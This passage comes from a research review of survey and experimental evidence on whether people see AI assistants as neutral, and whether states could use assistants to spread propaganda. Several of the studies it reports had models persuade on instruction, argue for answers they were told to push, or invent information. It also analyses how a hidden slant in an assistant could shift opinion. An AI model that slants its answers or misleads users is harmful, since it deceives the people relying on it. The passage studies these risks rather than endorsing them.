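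### Whether people answer honestly

All of this evidence depends on what people in authoritarian states are willing to tell a researcher. Someone who says she trusts Channel One may mean it, or she may think that is the safe answer.

Researchers use list experiments to check whether people hide their opinions in surveys. They show some people a list of three politicians and ask how many they support, without asking which. Other people get the same list with Putin added. If the first group supports 1.2 politicians on average and the second supports 2.0, about 80 per cent of people support Putin, though nobody has had to say whether they do. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) estimated his support this way at about 80 per cent in early 2015, within 10 points of the answer from direct questions.

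In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated their list experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022. The lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the opinion polls, but placebo lists indicated that the method itself was lowering the estimates. On balance, they think Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested.

The evidence from China is more divided. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports support for the Communist Party above 90 per cent in direct questions, but between 50 and 70 per cent in list experiments. An earlier list experiment, described in *Making the List*, found only 4 points more distrust than direct questions. List experiments tend to underestimate support, which may explain part of the larger gap, but this bias would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

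Fear could easily produce an effect as small as Shirikov's. If 5 per cent of the people who claimed to support Putin were cautious critics who called every story from a state outlet true and half of the stories from independent outlets true, they alone would create a difference of 2.5 percentage points. His other results make this less likely. Frightened people are unlikely to have told a pollster that Channel One wasn't independent, or to have dismissed a flattering story about Putin and the Pope. The quiz also gave people a reason to be accurate because, as Shirikov (2024) points out, they would see their results at the end.

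If fear had shaped people's answers in Huang's experiment, they should have praised the government after reading propaganda, but they criticised it. Their answers about protest are more doubtful, because a reminder of the state's power might make people less willing to protest, or only less willing to admit that they would, even in an anonymous survey that used a common code word for protest. Caution might also explain why Wu's participants gave higher ratings to foreigners who supported the government.

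Blum and Shirikov ran their experiments before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The government has since made honest answers riskier and forced out much of the independent press. Russia fell from 150th place in the World Press Freedom Index in 2021 to 172nd in 2026, according to the think tank CEPA. *Can Russians Learn to Recognize Propaganda?* (Shirikov and Syunyaev, 2024) still concludes that many Russians genuinely trust state outlets, but it has become harder to tell how many.

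### Whose discount an assistant could remove

Only some citizens discount messages from their own state. About 80 per cent of Putin's strong supporters in Shirikov's survey trusted at least one state television channel, compared with about 20 per cent of his strong critics. An AI assistant that repeated Channel One's claims without naming the channel would therefore make them little more credible to strong supporters, and might make them less credible by omitting a name that many supporters trust.

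A government could therefore lose belief overall by hiding its role from its own citizens. If 70 per cent of an audience supported the government and hiding its name lowered belief among them by 2 points, belief among everyone else would have to rise by almost 5 points to offset the loss. Those other citizens are also the most likely to reject the content. A critic who distrusts Channel One and thinks its account of the West is wrong will probably still think so when an assistant gives the same account.

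Citizens with no strong loyalties, and those who distrust state media but agree with some of its content, are more promising audiences for a government that hides its role as the source. Weak nationalists in China may be an example. The surveys don't show how large these groups are, which matters more to the case against AI assistants than average trust in state media.

Blum's results also complicate the idea that people see assistants as neutral. Regular viewers of Russian state news judged the state's reports to be less biased than independent ones when the reports were unlabeled. These viewers might therefore see an assistant that set out both sides of a dispute as more biased than one that told the news as Channel One does.

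## Surveys of whether people think AI assistants are neutral

Pollsters could test the argument's second premise, that people take AI assistants to be neutral, by asking people directly, but most have instead asked whether people use assistants for politics, trust them, or think their answers are accurate. One person can answer these questions very differently. A voter might ask ChatGPT about a candidate because it is quick, believe little of the answer until she checks it, usually find it correct, and still think ChatGPT leans left.

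### How many people ask assistants about politics

Recent estimates of how many Americans use AI chatbots for political information range from 8 to 44 per cent, mainly because pollsters count different things. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) counts everyone who ever uses a chatbot to learn about politics, while Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) counts only people who were using one for that autumn's elections. Shin's *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (2026) analyses a survey by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis, which asked about the past week. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a Change Research poll that asked voters about their plans.

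| Survey | Dates and sample | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidenbaum Center (Shin) | October 2025, 2,954 adults | Got political information from a chatbot in the past week | About 20% |
| Verasight | 6–16 March 2026, 1,000 adults | Ever uses chatbots to learn about politics | 44% |
| Change Research (Caucus AI) | 5–10 May 2026, 1,892 registered voters | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
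| Pew Research Center | 12–18 October 2026, 5,273 adults | Using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |

Even the Weidenbaum figure includes many people who came across politics while using a chatbot for something else. Only a third of the people in that figure said they had used a chatbot to find information about politics. That third makes up about 7 per cent of adults, close to Pew's figure a year later.

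*European Voters Turn to Artificial Intelligence for Information About Elections* (2026), published by the Armenian news site mitk.am, reports a survey of 5,113 people in Britain, Denmark and Germany by two researchers at the University of Strathclyde. Of those aged 18 to 24, 65 per cent had used a chatbot for some political purpose, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 65 or over. People who used chatbots for politics tended to be more engaged in politics and to trust traditional media more, although the researchers had expected chatbots to attract people who had lost faith in newspapers and television. Only about 9.6 per cent of respondents said they used AI because they distrusted other sources.

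Many users ask an assistant to check what someone else has told them. Among Americans who used chatbots for the 2026 elections, 71 per cent wanted to know whether things they had heard or read elsewhere were accurate, while 40 per cent wanted suggestions on how to vote. Fact-checking was also the most common purpose in Verasight's poll. These users seem to treat the assistant as a referee, which is indirect evidence that they don't think it belongs to a side. If a voter checks a party's claim with an assistant because she doubts the party, she has already begun to discount the claim, but she may stop discounting it if the assistant repeats it.

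### Trust, and why the polls disagree

Few people say they trust chatbots on politics. In the Weidenbaum survey, 12 per cent of Americans trusted political information from chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always", compared with 20 per cent for social media and 37 per cent for traditional media. More than half "almost never" trusted chatbots. In the Strathclyde survey, 29 per cent trusted chatbots for political information and just over 61 per cent did not.

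Those figures include people who have never used a chatbot. The American Press Institute's *Strengths and weaknesses of news sources* ranks chatbots last of four news sources for confidence among Americans aged 13 and over, behind local news, national news and independent creators. But among people who use each source, confidence in chatbots was similar to confidence in creators and only slightly lower than confidence in news outlets. Using chatbots may have raised these users' confidence, or people who distrust chatbots may avoid them.

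Polls comparing AI with governments and politicians have produced contradictory results. Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* reports a poll by the firm Proof Strategies in which AI came out ahead. AI came out behind in *State of the facts 2026* (2026) by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. AI had its largest lead in the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys reported in Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more*.

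| Survey | What people judged | AI | Government or politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof Strategies (Government Technology), 10–14 November 2025, 1,501 Americans | Trust to provide reliable information | 37% (AI searches) | 31% (US government) |
| Change Research (Caucus AI), May 2026, 1,892 American voters | Which is more accurate about candidates | 14% (AI tools) | 36% (candidates) |
| AP-NORC, 29 July–10 August 2026, 1,036 Americans | Extremely or very likely to believe something it has verified | 9% (an AI bot or agent) | 19% (federal agencies) |
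| Global Dialogues (Project Liberty), 2025, about 1,050 people in 68 countries | Trust to act in my best interests | 58% (chatbot) | 28% (elected officials) |

The wording probably explains much of the disagreement. Someone can find AI searches reliable enough for everyday use and still not accept an AI's answer as proof. Candidates also know their own positions best, so a voter can prefer their information without thinking they are honest. Another 36 per cent of the voters in that poll thought neither source was accurate.

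The samples also differ. AP-NORC used a panel recruited by random sampling, while participants in the Global Dialogues used an AI-enabled interface, which may have discouraged people wary of AI from taking part.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues surveys, 58 per cent of participants trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and 28 per cent trusted their elected representatives. The organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives the usual summary, that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than their representatives. But participants rated the two separately, so the share who trusted chatbots and not representatives could be anything from 30 to 58 per cent. Trusting a chatbot to act in one's best interests also isn't the same as thinking it neutral, since people trust their own lawyers to take their side.

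People seem to judge assistants separately from the companies that make them. Across the 2025 surveys, 55 per cent trusted chatbots but about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* shows that the questions differed slightly. The chatbot question was about whether chatbots act in people's best interests, and the company question was about whether companies "do what is right". If the gap is real, many users who doubt a developer's motives don't extend that doubt to its product, even though the developer decides how the product answers.

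In August 2026, CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) covered newer results from the same organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project. In the project's own account, 46.7 per cent of respondents preferred AI help with decisions about local services, and 35.8 per cent preferred human help. One question came close to asking about neutrality. It asked who would weigh respondents' interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life. Almost 40 per cent chose an AI system and about 31 per cent chose a person, though only 3.7 per cent would let AI make the decision.

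These international figures pool all countries, so they can't show whether people who live with state-controlled media judge AI assistants differently. The difference could be large, because a Russian who trusts Channel One and an American who distrusts Congress would be comparing AI with very different governments.

### Direct questions about bias

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct survey question on neutrality. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 British voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. They asked people who had recently used a chatbot for political information, equivalent to 13 per cent of voters, whether its replies had leaned left, leaned right or been "politically neutral or balanced". Among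 those who gave an opinion, 62 per cent chose neutral. The other 38 per cent chose left or right, and the difference between the two was too small to show that either answer was more common.

This is the best survey evidence for the second premise, but it covers few people. If 62 per cent of those users found the replies neutral, that is only about 8 per cent of voters. The neutral option also described the chatbot as giving "each side of the argument a fair hearing", but a reply can mention both sides and still make one sound much stronger.

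A larger share of these users, 87 per cent, thought the replies were accurate. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them found the replies accurate but slanted. Many of Putin's supporters held a similar view of Channel One.

Other polls combine political bias with inaccuracy or discrimination. The Center Square's *Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (2026) reports a poll of 2,585 people from 1 to 4 June 2026, in which 57 per cent of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide "accurate and unbiased information". Someone who thinks AI is unbiased but unreliable would give the same answer as someone who thinks it spreads propaganda. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) includes an international Ipsos poll question on whether people trust AI not to "discriminate or show bias toward any group of people". A person could trust AI to treat ethnic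 groups fairly and still expect it to favour a party.

AP-NORC's survey provides less direct evidence. It asked how likely people were to believe something for each of twelve reasons. Thirty-nine per cent were extremely or very likely to believe information from a non-partisan source, while only 9 per cent said the same of information verified by an AI bot, the lowest figure of the twelve. If Americans thought of AI as just another non-partisan source, these figures should be closer. They may think that AI is non-partisan but often wrong. In the same survey, only 20 per cent thought it easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

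### Answers rated without the model's name

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people judge actual answers rather than AI in general. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs and judged their slant, without knowing which model had written which (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). They made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each.

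On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw one in all eight companies' models, compared with seven for Democrats. Participants perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. The second strongest was in models from Elon Musk's xAI, which promotes its commitment to unbiased output. Average ratings for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

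One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and participants saw it as left-leaning.

People can therefore see a slant when someone asks them to look for one and gives them a second answer for comparison. Ordinary users usually get neither the request nor the second answer. The questions were also about American politics, where many people know what each side would say. If a model described a foreign border dispute as one of the governments does, most Americans wouldn't know what it had left out. DeepSeek's rating on subjects like school vouchers isn't evidence of how neutral people would find its answers about China.

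Because the researchers hid the models' names, the ratings measure reactions to the text, not beliefs about ChatGPT or DeepSeek. They also don't measure accuracy, since readers may see a correct statement as slanted if it favours the other side. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants saw less slant, particularly Republicans, and were more willing to trust the answers. The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. A developer with a political aim could use the same words to make a slanted answer seem fair.

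Perceptions of particular companies may not last. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray (2026) collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people. He defined a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping their approval balanced. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal by this standard, but those from xAI's Grok did not. This nearly reverses the positions of Google and xAI in the earlier study. The models may have changed, or the difference may come from the method, since Stray took questions from Reddit and measured approval instead of perceived slant.

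### Differences between parties

Two surveys found little difference between Republicans' and Democrats' trust in chatbots, although Republicans might be expected to trust them less if they think assistants lean left. In the Weidenbaum survey, only about one in ten people in each party trusted chatbots for political information. Use was also similar, at 22 per cent of Republicans and 19 per cent of Democrats. The American Press Institute found no significant party difference in confidence in chatbots, but Democrats had much more confidence than Republicans in local and national news.

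Party affiliation matters much more to trust in an openly political source. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Among Democrats, it fell from 72 to 41 per cent. Americans' trust in chatbots apparently doesn't yet depend on their party. But so few people trust chatbots at all that there is little room for a party difference to appear.

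In an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison had participants talk with ChatGPT, then asked whether it had a strong or weak bias to the left or right, or was "relatively neutral". In the control group, which had read no warning about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their own party.

DiGiuseppe and Robison counted only bias against a participant's own party, so a Democrat who thought ChatGPT leaned left was counted the same as one who thought it was neutral. If 30 per cent of each party saw a left-wing bias and nobody saw a right-wing one, this measure would be 30 per cent for Republicans and zero for Democrats. ChatGPT had also just argued against something each participant believed, which may have made it seem more biased than usual.

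### A firm belief or no opinion

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that most of their control group had no strong opinion about the political bias of language models, and their results exclude anyone who answered "don't know". A one-paragraph warning about ChatGPT's training data, which said that it favoured the other party, raised the share of both Republicans and Democrats who saw a bias against their side, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Some participants may only have repeated what they had just read. Still, people with a settled belief in ChatGPT's neutrality would probably have been harder to persuade.

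Most people seem to use "neutral" to mean that they haven't thought of a reason to suspect bias. The second premise is too strong for the general public, most of whom say they don't trust chatbots on politics. It better fits people who already use them for politics, since most of those in the British survey found the replies balanced. Whether it holds in countries with state-controlled media is largely unknown.

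A user who has never considered whether an assistant is biased has no reason to discount its answers for bias, so the argument about propaganda doesn't depend on users firmly believing that assistants are neutral. But an assistant could lose this advantage quickly if users begin to suspect bias. Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while some left-wing organisers have urged people to stop using ChatGPT. The British survey came before both, so its 62 per cent figure may already be out of date.

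### Stated trust and persuasion

People who tell pollsters they distrust chatbots may still believe a particular answer, especially if it gives reasons they find convincing. Peterson and Allamong found a similar gap between trust and persuasion with unfamiliar news outlets such as RT. When their warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the reduction depended on how much participants had trusted AI beforehand.

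Asking people whether a chatbot influenced them isn't much better, because they can't know what they would have thought without it. About half of the British users in Luettgau and colleagues' survey said the replies had influenced their perspective. Among those who named a direction, 63 per cent said the influence was liberal, though most users had called the replies neutral. Some may have missed a slant, but a balanced reply could also have changed their views by correcting a mistake.

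Surveys also record trust in a few categories, although it varies by degree. Suppose a voter's trust is 0.4 in an assistant and 0.1 in a state broadcaster. She would probably tell a pollster that she trusts neither. But if she is undecided about a claim, then under the discounting formula, hearing it from the broadcaster should raise her belief from 0.50 to 0.53, and hearing it from the assistant should raise it to 0.63. An assistant that repeats a government's claim can therefore make it more believable to people who distrust assistants, as long as they distrust the government more.

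## Experiments that compare AI with other sources

If people believe AI assistants more because they think assistants are neutral, the same message should persuade more readers when it is attributed to an AI than when it is attributed to a person. Experimenters can test this in a way surveys can't, by changing the source named on a message, as Hovland and Weiss did with *Pravda*.

### Early tests of the machine heuristic

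Supporters of opposing parties often read the same news report and each think it is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies from 2019 to 2024 in which this reaction was weaker when people thought the text came from a machine. Waddell (2019) found that partisan Republicans saw less bias in news credited to a machine than to a human. Craig and Choi (2024) found that AI labels weakened the hostile media effect in a general American sample. Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023) found less motivated reasoning about COVID-19 corrections when the corrections came from an AI instead of human experts.

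These results support the machine heuristic, but mostly for judgements of bias, and a reader can call a report unbiased without believing it. The results may also be out of date. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots, and more negative news coverage since the release of ChatGPT, may have made people warier of AI.

### ChatGPT and a news-rating service

A more recent experiment compared ChatGPT with Ground News, a service that classifies news coverage as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines on a scale from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw Ground News's labels, a third saw the same labels reversed, and a fourth saw ChatGPT's verdict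 on whether each headline was accurate.

Ground News's labels raised accuracy ratings when a headline matched the reader's politics, but readers discounted the labels when it didn't. ChatGPT's verdicts raised ratings by about the same amount in both cases. Hoq and colleagues infer that people saw ChatGPT as more neutral, though they don't report asking participants about its neutrality.

Despite the paper's title, Ground News raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT did on average. That average is a poor measure of ChatGPT's influence, because some of its verdicts were unfavourable. If its verdicts had raised half of the ratings by 2 points and lowered the other half by 1, the average would have risen by only 0.5, even though every rating had changed. Headlines that ChatGPT called accurate got much higher ratings than those it called inaccurate. Some of that gap would probably exist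 without ChatGPT, since the headlines it rejected may have looked less plausible to begin with.

The bigger problem is that the two sources gave readers different information. ChatGPT judged whether a headline was accurate, while Ground News showed which way the coverage leaned. A conservative who doubts a headline because Ground News labels it left-leaning has believed Ground News. The results for readers who saw reversed labels support this interpretation. The advantage of headlines that matched their politics shrank or became a disadvantage, which wouldn't have happened if they had ignored the labels. Much of the apparent distrust of Ground News may therefore have been distrust of the other side's news, which ChatGPT's verdicts provoked less because they didn't mention sides.

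There is better evidence that conservatives distrusted the service itself. Ground News's labels were less persuasive for conservatives than for liberals and moderates, and made conservatives less willing to share headlines. ChatGPT's average effect was similar across political groups, but it varied with readers' politics when Hoq and colleagues analysed favourable and unfavourable verdicts separately. Liberals, for example, reacted most strongly when ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate.

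### The same message from an AI or a person

Experiments that change only the stated author avoid this problem. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected factual errors. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

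The messages moved support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.7 to 2.0. The AI label could therefore have increased the messages' effect by about a fifth at most. Messages with the human expert label moved support about 1 point more than those with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants noticed the labels, since 92 per cent of those who saw one believed it.

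Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views, and readers had little reason to distrust a policy expert. Because readers weren't discounting the human source, an AI assistant couldn't gain an advantage by avoiding that discount. The data also come from 2024, and both labels included the word "expert", which may have made the two sources seem more alike.

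*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested beliefs that people hold much more firmly. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds of conversation. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, with no detectable difference between participants who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to an expert.

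Participants who were told their partner was an expert were not explicitly told that the expert was human. In their comments afterwards, 45 per cent of them clearly described a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the AI persuaded people with facts and evidence, and that a human who could produce the same facts as calmly would be equally persuasive.

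Comparing AI with a policy expert favors the human source. *Artificial Influence?* also compared it with an ordinary person, in an experiment with 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. All of them talked with GPT-4o, which was presented as ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow survey participant who disagreed with them. The expert label increased the persuasive effect, but the ChatGPT label was not significantly more persuasive than the fellow-participant label, even though a stranger who has already taken the other side is neither neutral nor an authority.

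The researchers also measured how objective and knowledgeable participants thought AI was. People who thought it more objective were not detectably more persuaded by a partner they knew to be ChatGPT. Goel (2025), one of the researchers, concludes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that ChatGPT's identity as a source explains little of its persuasiveness. That is probably right for this experiment, but the researchers measured beliefs about neutrality and did not change them. If people who think AI is objective also hold their other beliefs more stubbornly, for instance, that could hide a real effect of perceived neutrality.

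Other evidence suggests that attributing a message to an AI either makes no difference or makes it less persuasive. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI and human communicators were equally able to change perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI rather than a human, especially an expert. People may still be influenced by an argument they judge harshly. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

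In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, AI labels did reduce belief in an AI-generated image's implied claim, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. It makes sense that labels affect images differently from written arguments, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### When an AI seems less neutral than a person

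In an experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the label given to a debate partner made a large difference, in the opposite direction from what they had predicted. They recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Participants debated with Anthropic's Claude about a conspiracy theory they believed, except for a control group, which discussed the fire service. Some of the debaters knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

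In the final sample of 554 people, confidence in the theory fell by 7 points on a 100-point scale among those who knew they were debating an AI, and by 13 points among those who thought they were debating a human. Those who knew it was an AI also rated their partner as less neutral, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale.

So participants saw the AI as less neutral than a student or a journalist. Perceived neutrality still seems to have mattered, because in a statistical analysis it accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.9-point gap in belief change. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, so some may have rated their partner as more neutral because they had changed their minds.

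The comparison also probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those they had tried to deceive, but similar people stayed in the group that knew about the AI. If such people made up a third of that group and didn't change their minds at all, the rest would have lost about 10 points, leaving a gap of 2 or 3 points instead of 6. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much of the result could come from removing the most suspicious participants from only one group.

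| Experiment | Supposed human partner or author | Advantage of the human's name over the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | 1.0 point, not significant |
| Boissin and colleagues | Expert | None detected |
| *Artificial Influence?* | Fellow survey participant | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | 5.9 points, significant |

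Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin and colleagues' because health matters more to people personally and because attitudes to AI have become more negative. None of these four experiments found that naming an AI as the source made a message more persuasive. An assistant could still help a state whose own name makes a message less persuasive, since avoiding that effect doesn't require the AI's name to add persuasiveness.

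### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

Most of these experiments involved a single message or conversation, but real users return to the same assistant and could learn to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do. Participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to invent information.

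In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer to a question they had been unsure about. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with it. Chance alone would have produced about 40 per cent agreement in the first experiment.

| | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
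|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participants never learned the correct answers | 90% | 88% | 89% |

People who learned the correct answers through feedback trusted a bad advisor less, although it still persuaded most of them. Without feedback, people trusted an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. A third experiment made the test harder by having the advisor dispute the correct answer each participant had been most confident in. With feedback, the advisor persuaded 67 per cent of people if it had been right before and 21 per cent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

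Users of an assistant rarely get this kind of feedback about politics. Someone can reveal the answer to a physics question a minute later, but not to the question of which government provoked a border clash. Many people have learned from others to distrust state broadcasters, without checking the broadcasts themselves. If an assistant has no reputation for bias, its users may never discover a consistent slant by using it, as the bootstrapping problem in the theory of source reliability would also suggest.

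People were also poor at working out why an advisor was wrong. When they knew an advisor had been wrong every time, they rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Someone who attributes a slanted answer to error has little reason to expect the next mistake to favour the same side.

These results can't show that people trust assistants because they are machines. In the first two experiments, the instructions mentioned only "an advisor" and warned that it might not always be correct. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83 per cent of the time and human advisors 65 per cent. But the humans wrote their own arguments, so participants may have followed the AI more often because of its better arguments, its better reputation or both. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with the AI were much more persuasive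 than its answer alone, so its arguments clearly explain part of its influence.

### History summaries with an unannounced slant

In the experiments where an AI debated participants, researchers told it what to argue for. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether an AI can shift opinions without such an instruction. They asked GPT-4o, in the role of a historian and teacher, to summarise the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of American student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. They also had it write versions with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing, and kept every version factually accurate.

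A sample of 1,912 Americans read either one version of these summaries or the Wikipedia text on the same events. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
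| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

Compared with Wikipedia, the ordinary summaries therefore shifted opinion about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones did. The shift from the ordinary summaries was small, 0.1 points on a scale with a range of 4, and wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. In Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell calls the effects modest. He expects that summaries of well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would have had no effect, because people already have firm views about them.

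The comparison shows that the two texts differed, but it can't show which was slanted, since Wikipedia isn't necessarily neutral. The researchers also didn't vary the source's name. The result still matters for propaganda because the readers saw no open argument they could resist. Someone who asks what happened in Seattle in 1919 isn't expecting persuasion, and if the answer persuades by emphasising some true facts over others, it contains no false statement for her to notice. The liberal framing moved even conservatives, by 0.19 points, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people mainly resist messages that conflict with their politics.

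A state's account of a little-known dispute might work the same way. But the conservative framing clearly moved only readers who were already conservative, so a hidden slant doesn't always persuade people who would have rejected an open one.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

According to the information-supply explanation, assistants persuade people by giving them many relevant facts quickly, whatever people think of the source. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence for it. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to persuade them on a political issue. The researchers varied the models, their training and the persuasive strategy in their instructions, then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation.

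Instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models that commercial developers had trained. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* reports that a separate study in the United States, Canada and Poland reached a similar conclusion.

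The models could persuade people even when some of their facts were wrong. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling another model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive. A government could probably persuade people just as well by having an assistant recite true facts that favour its case.

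If this explanation is right, an assistant's neutral image matters less than its ability to find arguments. The explanation also fits the experiments in which changing the named source of a message made little difference. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary who participants thought they were talking to, so their 44 per cent figure can't be used to judge how much the source matters.

The effect of adding facts may also depend on the source's credibility. Suppose a reader accepts each claim she can't check with a probability equal to her trust in the source. She would then accept about 15 of 25 such claims from an assistant she trusts at 0.6, but only about 5 of the same 25 from a state broadcaster she trusts at 0.2. Adding more of these claims would help the assistant three times as much as the broadcaster. But facts she already knows or can easily confirm should persuade her equally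 from either source.

### A state outlet against an assistant

No known experiment has shown people the same state message both under a state outlet's name and as an AI assistant's answer. The closest comparison, described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, involves a government agency that many people trusted. People liked vaccine messages written by GPT-3, an early language model, less when they were labeled as coming from an AI than when they were attributed to a human authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. People who trust their government, such as Putin's supporters in Russia, may therefore respond less favorably to its messages when they come through an AI. However, the experiment measured which messages people preferred, not what they believed.

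*Generative propaganda* describes an experiment with real material from a state-backed disinformation campaign. The researchers compared articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the website DC Weekly started using AI. That comparison can show whether AI helps propagandists write, but readers saw the text as a news article, not as an assistant's answer.

A direct test would have to separate the effect of the assistant's name from the effect of its format. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, a difference of about 3 points. If researchers compared a state broadcaster's article with an assistant's conversation, the conversation could be more persuasive by that much even if participants ignored the source. Researchers would need at least four groups, so that they could test both the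 state's name and the assistant's name on an article and on a conversation. They would also need participants who recognise the state outlet and distrust it, which few Americans did in the experiments with RT.

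## Experiments that tell people an assistant is biased or trying to persuade

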